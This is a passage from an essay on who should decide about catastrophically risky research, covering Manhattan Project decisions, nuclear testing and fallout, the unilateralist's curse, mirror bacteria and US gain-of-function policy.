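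In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to take the measurements, which showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the team directly why the data mattered.

The best-known part of the story, Compton's limit on the acceptable risk, is also the least certain. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces it to a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton had decided to go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, and LA-602 contains no probability. When Kent asked Bethe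 about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected an article that showed him gambling with the future of humanity, so Kent infers that he probably did say it.

If so, Compton was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, since roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. Kent applies the usual limits on radiation hazards to a global catastrophe. Even on assumptions very tolerant of risk, and with no value placed on future generations, he gets a maximum acceptable risk of about one in a million billion per year, and Compton's limit was three billion times as high.

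His reason was that he feared Germany would build the bomb first. A Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons could have cost many millions of lives, so even a small reduction in the chance of it might have outweighed 7,000 expected deaths. But Germany surrendered two months before the test, and the accounts of the limit don't mention anyone reconsidering it.

The people building the bomb also judged its danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* adds that Compton did not tell the president of his own university about the first nuclear reactor, which started up on the Chicago campus in December 1942. The public heard about ignition after the war, when Bethe assured a Senate committee that it seemed extremely unlikely, as Time reported. In March 1946, before the first underwater test, the Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman worried that a bomb might ignite the sea. He admitted he was no nuclear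 physicist, but wrote that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the bomb project, but had no clear effect.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By the summer of 1945 the first bombs were almost ready, and several scientists in Compton's laboratory began to consider their use. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They thought this knowledge obliged them to make suggestions, though they claimed no authority on politics.

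Their argument was mainly about what would happen after the war. The basic physics was common knowledge, so even with secrecy, other countries might catch up with the United States in three or four years. After that, having more bombs would not prevent a surprise attack on American cities. Only an international agreement with real controls could do that. If the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would hardly trust it when it proposed to abolish such weapons. The committee therefore suggested a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, then the name of the wartime allies. The United States might then use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. The committee argued that even people who expected no agreement should prefer to delay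 a demonstration, because an early one would start the arms race before the United States had built up a large stockpile.

Military censors inked over parts of the report. They removed one full sentence from the passage explaining that scientists had begun the work because they feared Germany would make the weapon. They also changed a clause saying that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone".

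The advice went to the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy afterwards. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee's members included Conant, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and officials from the navy and the State Department. The committee also heard from executives of DuPont, Westinghouse, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, which had worked on the project.

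The physicists Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised the Interim Committee as its Scientific Panel. In their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), written five days after the Franck Report, they said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the committee agreed with them on 21 June. The committee favoured using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

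The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, then tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of peace and refused to surrender. They accepted that the bomb might then be necessary, but asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. The Nuclear Museum reports that Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Officials later drew up lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", probably to retaliate against them.

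Compton also had his staff polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 secret ballots:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
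| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work secret and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 72 percent wanted some demonstration before full use. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean dropping a bomb on an inhabited target, so an official could read the result as support for either a warning or the bombing of Hiroshima.

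The appeals also came too late to affect the research. If fear of a German bomb had made the work necessary, it was no longer necessary after Germany surrendered in May, but the project continued because by then its results had another use. Scientists who objected could sign a petition, but the officials they were petitioning controlled its delivery.

### The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

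The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Teller and others now wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to start fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful. This time the government asked scientists before the weapon existed. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the work, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to pursue it. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Conant, Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi.

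Eight of the nine members met at the end of October. They thought a concerted effort had a better-than-even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight advised against such an effort. They disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the weapon whatever other countries did.

The six members of the majority, who included Oppenheimer and Conant, thought nobody should ever build a hydrogen bomb. There was no natural limit to its size, so using it would mean killing civilians on a scale that no military purpose could justify, and they feared it might become "a weapon of genocide". They were also alarmed by the radioactivity that a few such bombs might spread around the world. They did not think an American hydrogen bomb would deter the Soviet Union from building one. If the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively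 with its atomic bombs. They thought renouncing the weapon would set an example of limits on war.

Fermi and Rabi condemned the hydrogen bomb even more strongly than the majority did, as "an evil thing considered in any light". They regarded the mere knowledge of how to make it as a danger to humanity, so they objected to the research as well as the bomb. But they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They expected to notice a serious violation because tests could be detected from a distance, and, like the majority, they thought atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Unlike the majority's advice, their advice against going ahead depended partly on the Soviet response.

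Supporters of the bomb answered that even a temporary Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. Truman asked three officials to advise him: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Lilienthal had serious doubts. The three met with the president for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue. The public knew about the debate because a senator had mentioned the project on television in November, but the committee's reasons stayed secret for more than twenty years.

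Truman was right that the Soviet Union could build the bomb, and it was already trying. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account undermines the majority's hope of leading by example. It does less damage to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because Truman would have learned something from a refusal, and asking would have taken little time. The United States did not find a workable design until 1951. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued that the country could safely have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up.

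### The attempt at international ownership

The United States had made one serious attempt to prevent this race. In January 1946 it asked a committee led by Acheson, the under secretary of state, to study international control of atomic energy. Lilienthal led the committee's board of consultants, and Oppenheimer developed many of the board's ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report appeared that March.

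The Franck Report had suggested rationing uranium ore, or tracking every pound of it from the mine onwards. The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A country that runs mines and enrichment plants for peaceful purposes already has most of what it needs to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions, and every country would have a motive to outwit them. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous activities itself: mining, the production of bomb material, and research on explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as making radioactive materials for medicine, under licence.

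This would have made violations much easier to recognise. If no country may run a uranium mine, any unauthorised mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would do advanced research so that its inspectors understood the technology at least as well as any cheat. It would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, and other countries would have their own plants to respond with.

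Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, kept the idea of ownership but added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then negotiate controls. It also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent.

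The order of the steps was an obstacle. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that others were not building bombs. Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto made agreement harder, but there is little reason to think the original version would have succeeded. Stalin had already ordered a large effort to build a Soviet bomb, and the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations.

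### Fallout and the people who never agreed to it

The US Navy moved Bikini Atoll's 167 inhabitants away in March 1946, after asking them to leave for the good of mankind. Bikini is in the Marshall Islands, where the United States set off 67 nuclear explosions between 1946 and 1958. For most of that time, the United States governed the islands on behalf of the United Nations and had a duty to protect the islanders' health.

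Scientists at Los Alamos knew that radioactivity could become a worldwide problem. LA-602 warned that even a fusion reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere with catastrophic results. The following year, the classified report *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cause such contamination.

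The worst exposure came from Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954 that was far more powerful than its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. American forces took about two days to evacuate Rongelap, and many of its people developed burns and lost hair. The Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the tests continued.

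The people of Rongelap were bystanders when the ash fell, but American doctors began to study them within days and continued for decades. A US advisory committee found in 1995 that officials had not exposed them on purpose, but that the doctors had often failed to explain which procedures were research and which were treatment. The Code's rule on consent applied to the blood samples the doctors took, but not to the bomb test that had exposed the islanders.

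People much further away were also exposed. Fallout from large explosions circled the globe, and radioactive strontium passed from grass into milk and then into children's bones. The danger to any one child was small and disputed, but every large test in the atmosphere caused some exposure, whereas an escape from a laboratory may or may not happen. Linus Pauling, the American chemist, sued to stop the testing.

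The courts gave victims of the nuclear tests little help. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* describes a 1987 case in which people injured by radiation sued the US government for negligence. A federal appeals court held that safety decisions were part of the policy decision to test, which the law shields from such claims. It added that judges were "ill-equipped" to assess those decisions and that reviewing them could hamper future weapons tests. Congress created a compensation scheme for some victims in 1990.

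### The test bans as limits on research

Public alarm about fallout helped produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. France and China refused to join, and China held the last atmospheric test in 1980. The treaty protected bystanders well but did little to slow the development of weapons, because the three countries moved their tests underground, where they could learn most of what they wanted without spreading fallout.

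The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion but does not restrict theory, computer simulation or tests without a nuclear chain reaction. The United States has relied on these methods to maintain its weapons since its last explosive test in 1992, which suggests that many of the earlier explosions would be hard to justify as necessary today. A network of stations can detect the seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles from an explosion, so the ban is much easier to check than a ban on research in general would be.

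Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, it is still not in force. It can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the resumption of nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. At the time, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion this century.

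### Where the Nuremberg Code would have applied

The judges at Nuremberg issued their code in August 1947, a year after the first nuclear explosions at Bikini and two years before the debate over the hydrogen bomb. A nuclear test is an experiment, and several of the code's ten points would have been useful if officials had extended them to bystanders. Point 7 requires preparation against even remote possibilities of injury, which would have meant evacuating Rongelap before the Castle Bravo test instead of two days after it. The consent requirement would have given the people of Bikini a right to refuse. They did agree to leave, but it is doubtful how freely a small community could answer the navy that occupied its islands.

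The Code doesn't cover dropping a bomb on a city, which is not an experiment in its sense, or research whose results are meant to kill. Point 6 compares the risk of an experiment with the humanitarian importance of the problem, which in medicine is usually a disease that exists whether or not anyone studies it. In an arms race, each country's research creates the problem that the other country's research is supposed to solve. In 1950, an American physicist could sincerely have judged the hydrogen bomb necessary because of Soviet work, and a Soviet physicist could have judged the same because of American work. Both could have met the necessity condition as they understood it, while together they made everyone less safe.

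The Code also makes the scientist in charge responsible for stopping an experiment. Oppenheimer was in charge at Los Alamos, but he could not have ended the project, and when he later advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, Truman overruled him. The Code's consent rule, however, makes no exception for the needs of the state, although defence lawyers at Nuremberg had argued that those needs come first. The American government relied on a similar argument in the Marshall Islands. It decided that national security justified endangering the islanders, who had no vote in the United States, though it was not trying to harm them.

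## Can scientists and their institutions be left to decide?

A country could let each scientist decide whether to do a dangerous experiment, or it could leave the decision to the government. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, compare these two arrangements with three that lie between them.

| Option | Who decides whether the experiment goes ahead | Who decides whether to publish | What is compulsory |
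|---|---|---|---|
| Individual discretion | The researcher | The researcher and the journal's editor | Nothing |
| Institutional control | The university's biosafety committee | The researcher and the editor | Physical safety and security |
| Institutional and governmental control | The university's biosafety committee | The researcher and the editor | Physical safety and security, licences for dual-use technologies, training, and checks on staff |
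| Independent authority | A body of scientists, security experts and ethicists | The same body | The same as under institutional and governmental control |
| Governmental control | The government | The government | The same as under institutional and governmental control |

(Under the second and third options, companies and government laboratories would make these decisions for themselves.)

Miller and Selgelid judge each option by how well it protects the public and how much freedom and scientific progress it preserves. They also ask whether the decision-makers know enough or have a conflict of interest, and whether the system could handle the number of cases.

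They reject individual discretion partly because of a study from 2001. Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and they published the result. The danger was that somebody might do the same to smallpox. Virologists could judge whether the change would work in smallpox, but not whether terrorists could get hold of the smallpox virus, because governments keep what they know about that secret. The scientists and editors therefore probably lacked information they needed to assess the risk of publishing.

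They think institutional control fails because it has no licensing or checks on staff and no advantage that makes up for this. They reject governmental control because governments tend to overvalue security and extend their own power, and may want dangerous work to continue in secret. The history of the hydrogen bomb partly supports that worry.

Miller and Selgelid regard the other two options as feasible and ethically justifiable, and don't choose between them. The independent authority looks better for species-endangering research because, as they concede, the university would still have an interest in approving its own projects under the third option. They worry that scientists will avoid important subjects if an authority can forbid publication after the work is done. But when a virus might escape, the most important decision is whether to allow the experiment, and an authority could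 make that decision before the work begins.

### The case for leaving it to scientists

The people who do an experiment usually understand it best. The American Medical Association's ethics council has claimed that physicians who do research are arguably in the best position to judge how others might misuse it. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that scientists govern themselves voluntarily in deciding what to publish.

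Scientists can also act before a law exists, and freedom of inquiry gives them some claim to decide. Miller and Selgelid treat that freedom as a human right and start from a presumption that research is permissible. Some scientists go further and hold, roughly, that they may make scientific decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of the knowledge. Douglas (2014) calls this view scientific isolationism in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. One could defend it as a division of labour, in which scientists find things out and others control how people use them. But this works only if others do control the uses. American ethics boards are instructed to ignore the long-range effects of applying knowledge, and the physicists at Los Alamos had very little say over the bomb once it existed.

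The best-known example of restraint concerns recombinant DNA, the technique of putting genetic material from one organism into another. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that a microbe engineered this way might escape and make people ill. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop such work until they could discuss its safety. The halt lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on conditions for resuming. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules that sorted the experiments by risk and matched them to levels of laboratory containment.

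It was an achievement, since no law had required anyone to stop. But the meeting was less high-minded than its reputation suggests. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian of science Luis Campos, who calls it "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Technical questions took up most of the time, and nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. According to Campos, the participants began to write guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability and laboratory leaks.

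Giving up a line of research for good is much harder than pausing it. The scientists at Asilomar were also deciding how to resume, so they lost months of work and not the whole field. Influenza researchers likewise paused their ferret experiments in January 2012, and a year later they themselves declared the pause over (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022, *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*).

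### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Some scientists have now asked their colleagues to do that. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not attack it. If it could find enough nutrients, it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody has made such an organism, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the ability to do so is at least a decade away.

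In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they asked funders to commit to not supporting this work and scientists to pause it.

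The call places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make the organism. A strong argument for the call is that mirror bacteria are probably not needed. Their main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and might make good drugs. The WHO notes that chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without bacteria. If we judge research by its ends, as Evans recommends, this dangerous research has a safer alternative.

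Several of the signatories were giving up their own work. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala had shared an American grant in 2019 to explore the technology. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, told Ornes that his work of the past 20 years "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe". Adamala and Glass describe themselves in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who seldom call for a ban.

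By spring 2026 the call had considerable support. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, had recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities had said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had issued a brief on the danger. The United States has also barred federal funding for mirror organisms.

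The dissenters mostly object to the scope of the restrictions. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubts that they will appear soon or would be a threat, and ranks the danger at "about position 382" on his list. Other critics point out that some sugars already occur in both normal and mirror forms, even on germs, and that the immune system recognises both. They want experiments on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who helped to raise the alarm, replies that nobody has seriously challenged the central hypothesis and that no economic gain justifies risking the whole human future.

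The hardest practical dispute is about ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Adamala wants researchers to stop before they make a mirror ribosome, because she thinks getting from there to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to make mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry does, and he thinks there is a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a living cell. If Adamala is right, a ban that covers only the finished organism will come too late.

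The call has probably halted little active work. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* suggests that no researchers are now trying to create mirror bacteria. The organism was a distant goal for the few groups that had worked towards it, and work on mirror molecules continues. Giving up a distant goal is easier for scientists than giving up a lucrative result that is a year away. They have also acted early enough for governments to make rules before anyone has a finished product to defend.

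### What the experts missed

The history of the warning also weakens the argument from expertise. After a team made the first mirror protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that ordinary life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism. Synthetic biologists did not seriously examine the problem for nearly 30 years. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. Glass remembers that everybody thought the idea was cool, but no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended.

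The inquiry that changed their minds began elsewhere, at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. The funder had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016 and began funding Esvelt's biosecurity work in 2019. In 2022, Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping they would find a mistake, but none did.

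So the necessary expertise existed, but it was spread across fields whose members seldom talked to each other. Scientists could assess the danger once somebody brought the right ones together and asked them to. It would be unwise to rely on specialists in a single field to assess it unprompted.

They also have reasons not to ask. Universities reward publication, so a scientist who suppresses a dangerous result damages his career. Miller and Selgelid add that scientists probably tend to value scientific progress more highly than other people do, and that companies have profits to consider. Companies also keep many discoveries secret, and the ethics committees that oversee universities generally don't review their research. Some scientists, such as Adamala and Glass, will act against their own interests, but individual discretion works only if everyone with the necessary skill does the same.

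Well-meaning researchers don't always pay attention to misuse either. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers who build software that processes language. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77 percent considered misuse at least somewhat important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. Almost a third took no steps to prevent it. Most had an ethics board available, yet only 37.5 percent felt positive about the support their institutions gave them. The sample is small, and people who worry about misuse may have been more likely to finish the survey, in which case researchers in general think about it even less.

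Institutions can respond by widening what they review, as Germany's committees on security-relevant research and Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review set out to do. A broader board can consider harm to society and add missing expertise, such as immunology. But it may still have an interest in approving its own institution's projects, and even an impartial board governs only its own institution.

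### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that leaving the decision to each scientist would produce too many harmful projects, even if every scientist were well informed and cared only about the common good. The problem arises whenever any one of several parties can act alone.

In their model, each party estimates the value of a project to the world. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Each party goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful, there is some probability *p* that a given party will wrongly judge it to be worthwhile. With *N* parties judging independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

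P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten laboratories could each make a dangerous virus, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one makes the virus. With 50 laboratories, that chance is about 92 percent. To bring the risk for ten laboratories down to 5 percent, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.5 percent.

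The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. Adding more people to a group usually makes their average estimate more accurate, but it also makes the highest estimate more extreme. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and released them, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

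The 40 percent figure holds only if the laboratories make mistakes independently. If they all learned from the same textbooks and rely on the same data, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one goes ahead will be closer to 5 percent. But when they are all wrong, none of them will warn the others. That was roughly the situation at the 2019 meeting on mirror bacteria, where a vote would have approved the project.

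### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

The obvious first step is for the parties to share their data and arguments until they agree, but people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when a scientist has to describe a weapon to ask whether he should publish the description.

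A scientist can correct her own estimate of a project's worth by asking what the project is likely to be worth if everyone else has decided against it. If they have, she is probably the one who is mistaken. In one version of the model, where a typical error has a size of 1, a party that is the only one able to act should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two parties the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that agents who reason well largely escape the problem. Bostrom and colleagues agree in theory, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation, and few important decisions come with a numerical scale.

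The scientist can defer in action, keeping her opinion but letting the group decide what to do. She might follow existing laws and customs, or propose a majority vote and accept the result. If the parties can't communicate, she can act only if she thinks a majority would approve. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research as a case in which scientists created a group procedure where none existed.

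If the ten laboratories vote and need six votes to proceed, the chance of wrongly approving the virus falls from 40 percent to about 3 in a million, again assuming their mistakes are independent.

The main objection is that deference would also have stopped people who turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret. Science also owes a good deal to people who defied their contemporaries. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly favour conformity.

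They reply that we may remember the successful rebels and forget the failures. They also suggest that scholars in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone may have helped correct this. Now that science rewards originality, the same bias may do more harm.

A stronger reply applies to species-endangering research. A group that wrongly blocks a useful experiment can change its mind later, although people may die in the meantime, but it can't reverse a pandemic. This is a reason for deference when the worst outcome is catastrophic and permanent, but not in ordinary science.

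But the unilateralist's curse doesn't justify giving everyone a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one party can block a project, a single mistaken party can stop a good one. If ten reviewers must all agree, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good study, the study has about a 40 percent chance of being blocked. A majority vote protects against one reviewer wrongly approving a study as well as one wrongly blocking it.

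Somebody must still decide who votes. The simplest electorate is everyone who could carry out the project, but this can leave out the people who thought hardest about the danger. A biologist who stops working on mirror bacteria because she fears them will eventually lose the ability to make them. Under this rule she would then lose her vote, leaving the decision to colleagues who carried on. The rule also excludes everyone who couldn't do the research but would suffer the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone affected, but leave the question open.

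A vote among scientists cannot bind someone who ignores it. A national law can, but only within one country. In one hypothetical example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing reflective particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

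## How have governments decided on gain-of-function research?

The United States has seldom used law to control gain-of-function research. Officials have mostly relied on deciding which research receives government grants, which does not restrict work funded by others. They have changed the rules repeatedly since 2011.

### Two papers on bird flu

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the ferret experiments by Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. No federal policy had required anyone to weigh the danger to the public before the experiments began. The first government decision therefore came in late 2011, when the teams had already made the viruses and *Science* and *Nature* were considering the papers.

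That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce this advice. The journals were willing to wait while officials looked for a way to share the details only with people who needed them, but nobody found a workable one. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. The board reviewed revised papers in March and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

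The board's criterion was whether the benefits of publishing outweighed the risk of misuse. The viruses already existed, so it was too late to ask whether anyone should make them. The Dutch government did have legal power over Fouchier's paper, because it treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export that needed a licence. Fouchier applied for one under protest and received it.

The researchers' own pause, which began in January 2012, was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. When the 39 scientists who had signed it declared it over, they told colleagues to keep waiting in any country that had not yet settled its rules, including the United States, and in laboratories elsewhere that used American money. The American health department issued its funding conditions the following month. The scientists had stopped voluntarily, but when many of them could start again depended on the government's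 control of grants.

Officials had also begun to check existing grants. A March 2012 policy required agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment on any of 15 listed germs and toxins. A list like this is easy to apply but can't include organisms that nobody has thought of.

### A pause, then three reviews in five years

In the summer of 2014, several American government laboratories had accidents with dangerous germs. That October, the White House halted new funding for work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who already had public or private funding to stop such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH let 10 of them resume before it ended.

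This was the most cautious American decision up to that point. The government stopped the work before it had proof of danger, then commissioned the assessments by Gryphon Scientific and Selgelid. It also limited the pause to a narrow set of research and allowed exceptions, so work on an animal model for MERS did not have to wait three years.

When NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, the health department introduced a special review. An NIH institute that wanted to fund the creation, transfer or use of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen had to send the project to a group of officials with expertise in science, security, law and ethics. The group applied eight criteria, including that the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic, that the benefits justified the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question, and that the project was ethically justifiable.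 The second and third of these resemble the proportionality and necessity conditions, which officials applied to a danger to the public.

In the first five years the group received only three projects. It approved the first two in 2018, allowing Kawaoka and Fouchier to continue their influenza work. The public learned of the approvals from a journalist in February 2019. The department had published neither the reviewers' names nor their reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether they had applied the criteria well.

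Few projects reached the group because the institute that wanted to fund a project first decided whether it qualified for review. NIH helped to fund bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan through the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, and decided that they did not qualify because the viruses had not been shown to infect people. In one experiment, mice given an altered virus became sicker than mice given the original. NIH later said that the viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it. But a review that begins only when a funder expects danger will miss experiments that turn out to be unexpectedly dangerous.

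In May 2024 the White House replaced the separate rules with a single policy, which covered a longer list of germs and gave scientists and universities the first duty to identify risky work. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. On 7 May, NIH (2025) withdrew its instructions for applying the policy, before anyone could learn how well it would work.

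### The suspension that began in 2025

The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready, which officials had 120 days to write. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* summarises the order as covering research that could or will make a natural pathogen or toxin "more dangerous to American citizens".

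NIH gave scientists until the end of June 2025 to declare whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis.

Tuberculosis is a poor fit for a rule about new pandemics. It already kills more than a million people a year, and scientists study resistant strains to find out why drugs fail and what might replace them. A strict reading of the rule would still cover experiments that produce resistant strains, because they give a pathogen a dangerous new property. Such a strain could harm someone if it escaped, but patients around the world already carry resistant tuberculosis, so the added danger is much smaller than that of a flu virus to which nobody is immune. Delaying the work would also delay any better treatment it would have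 led to.

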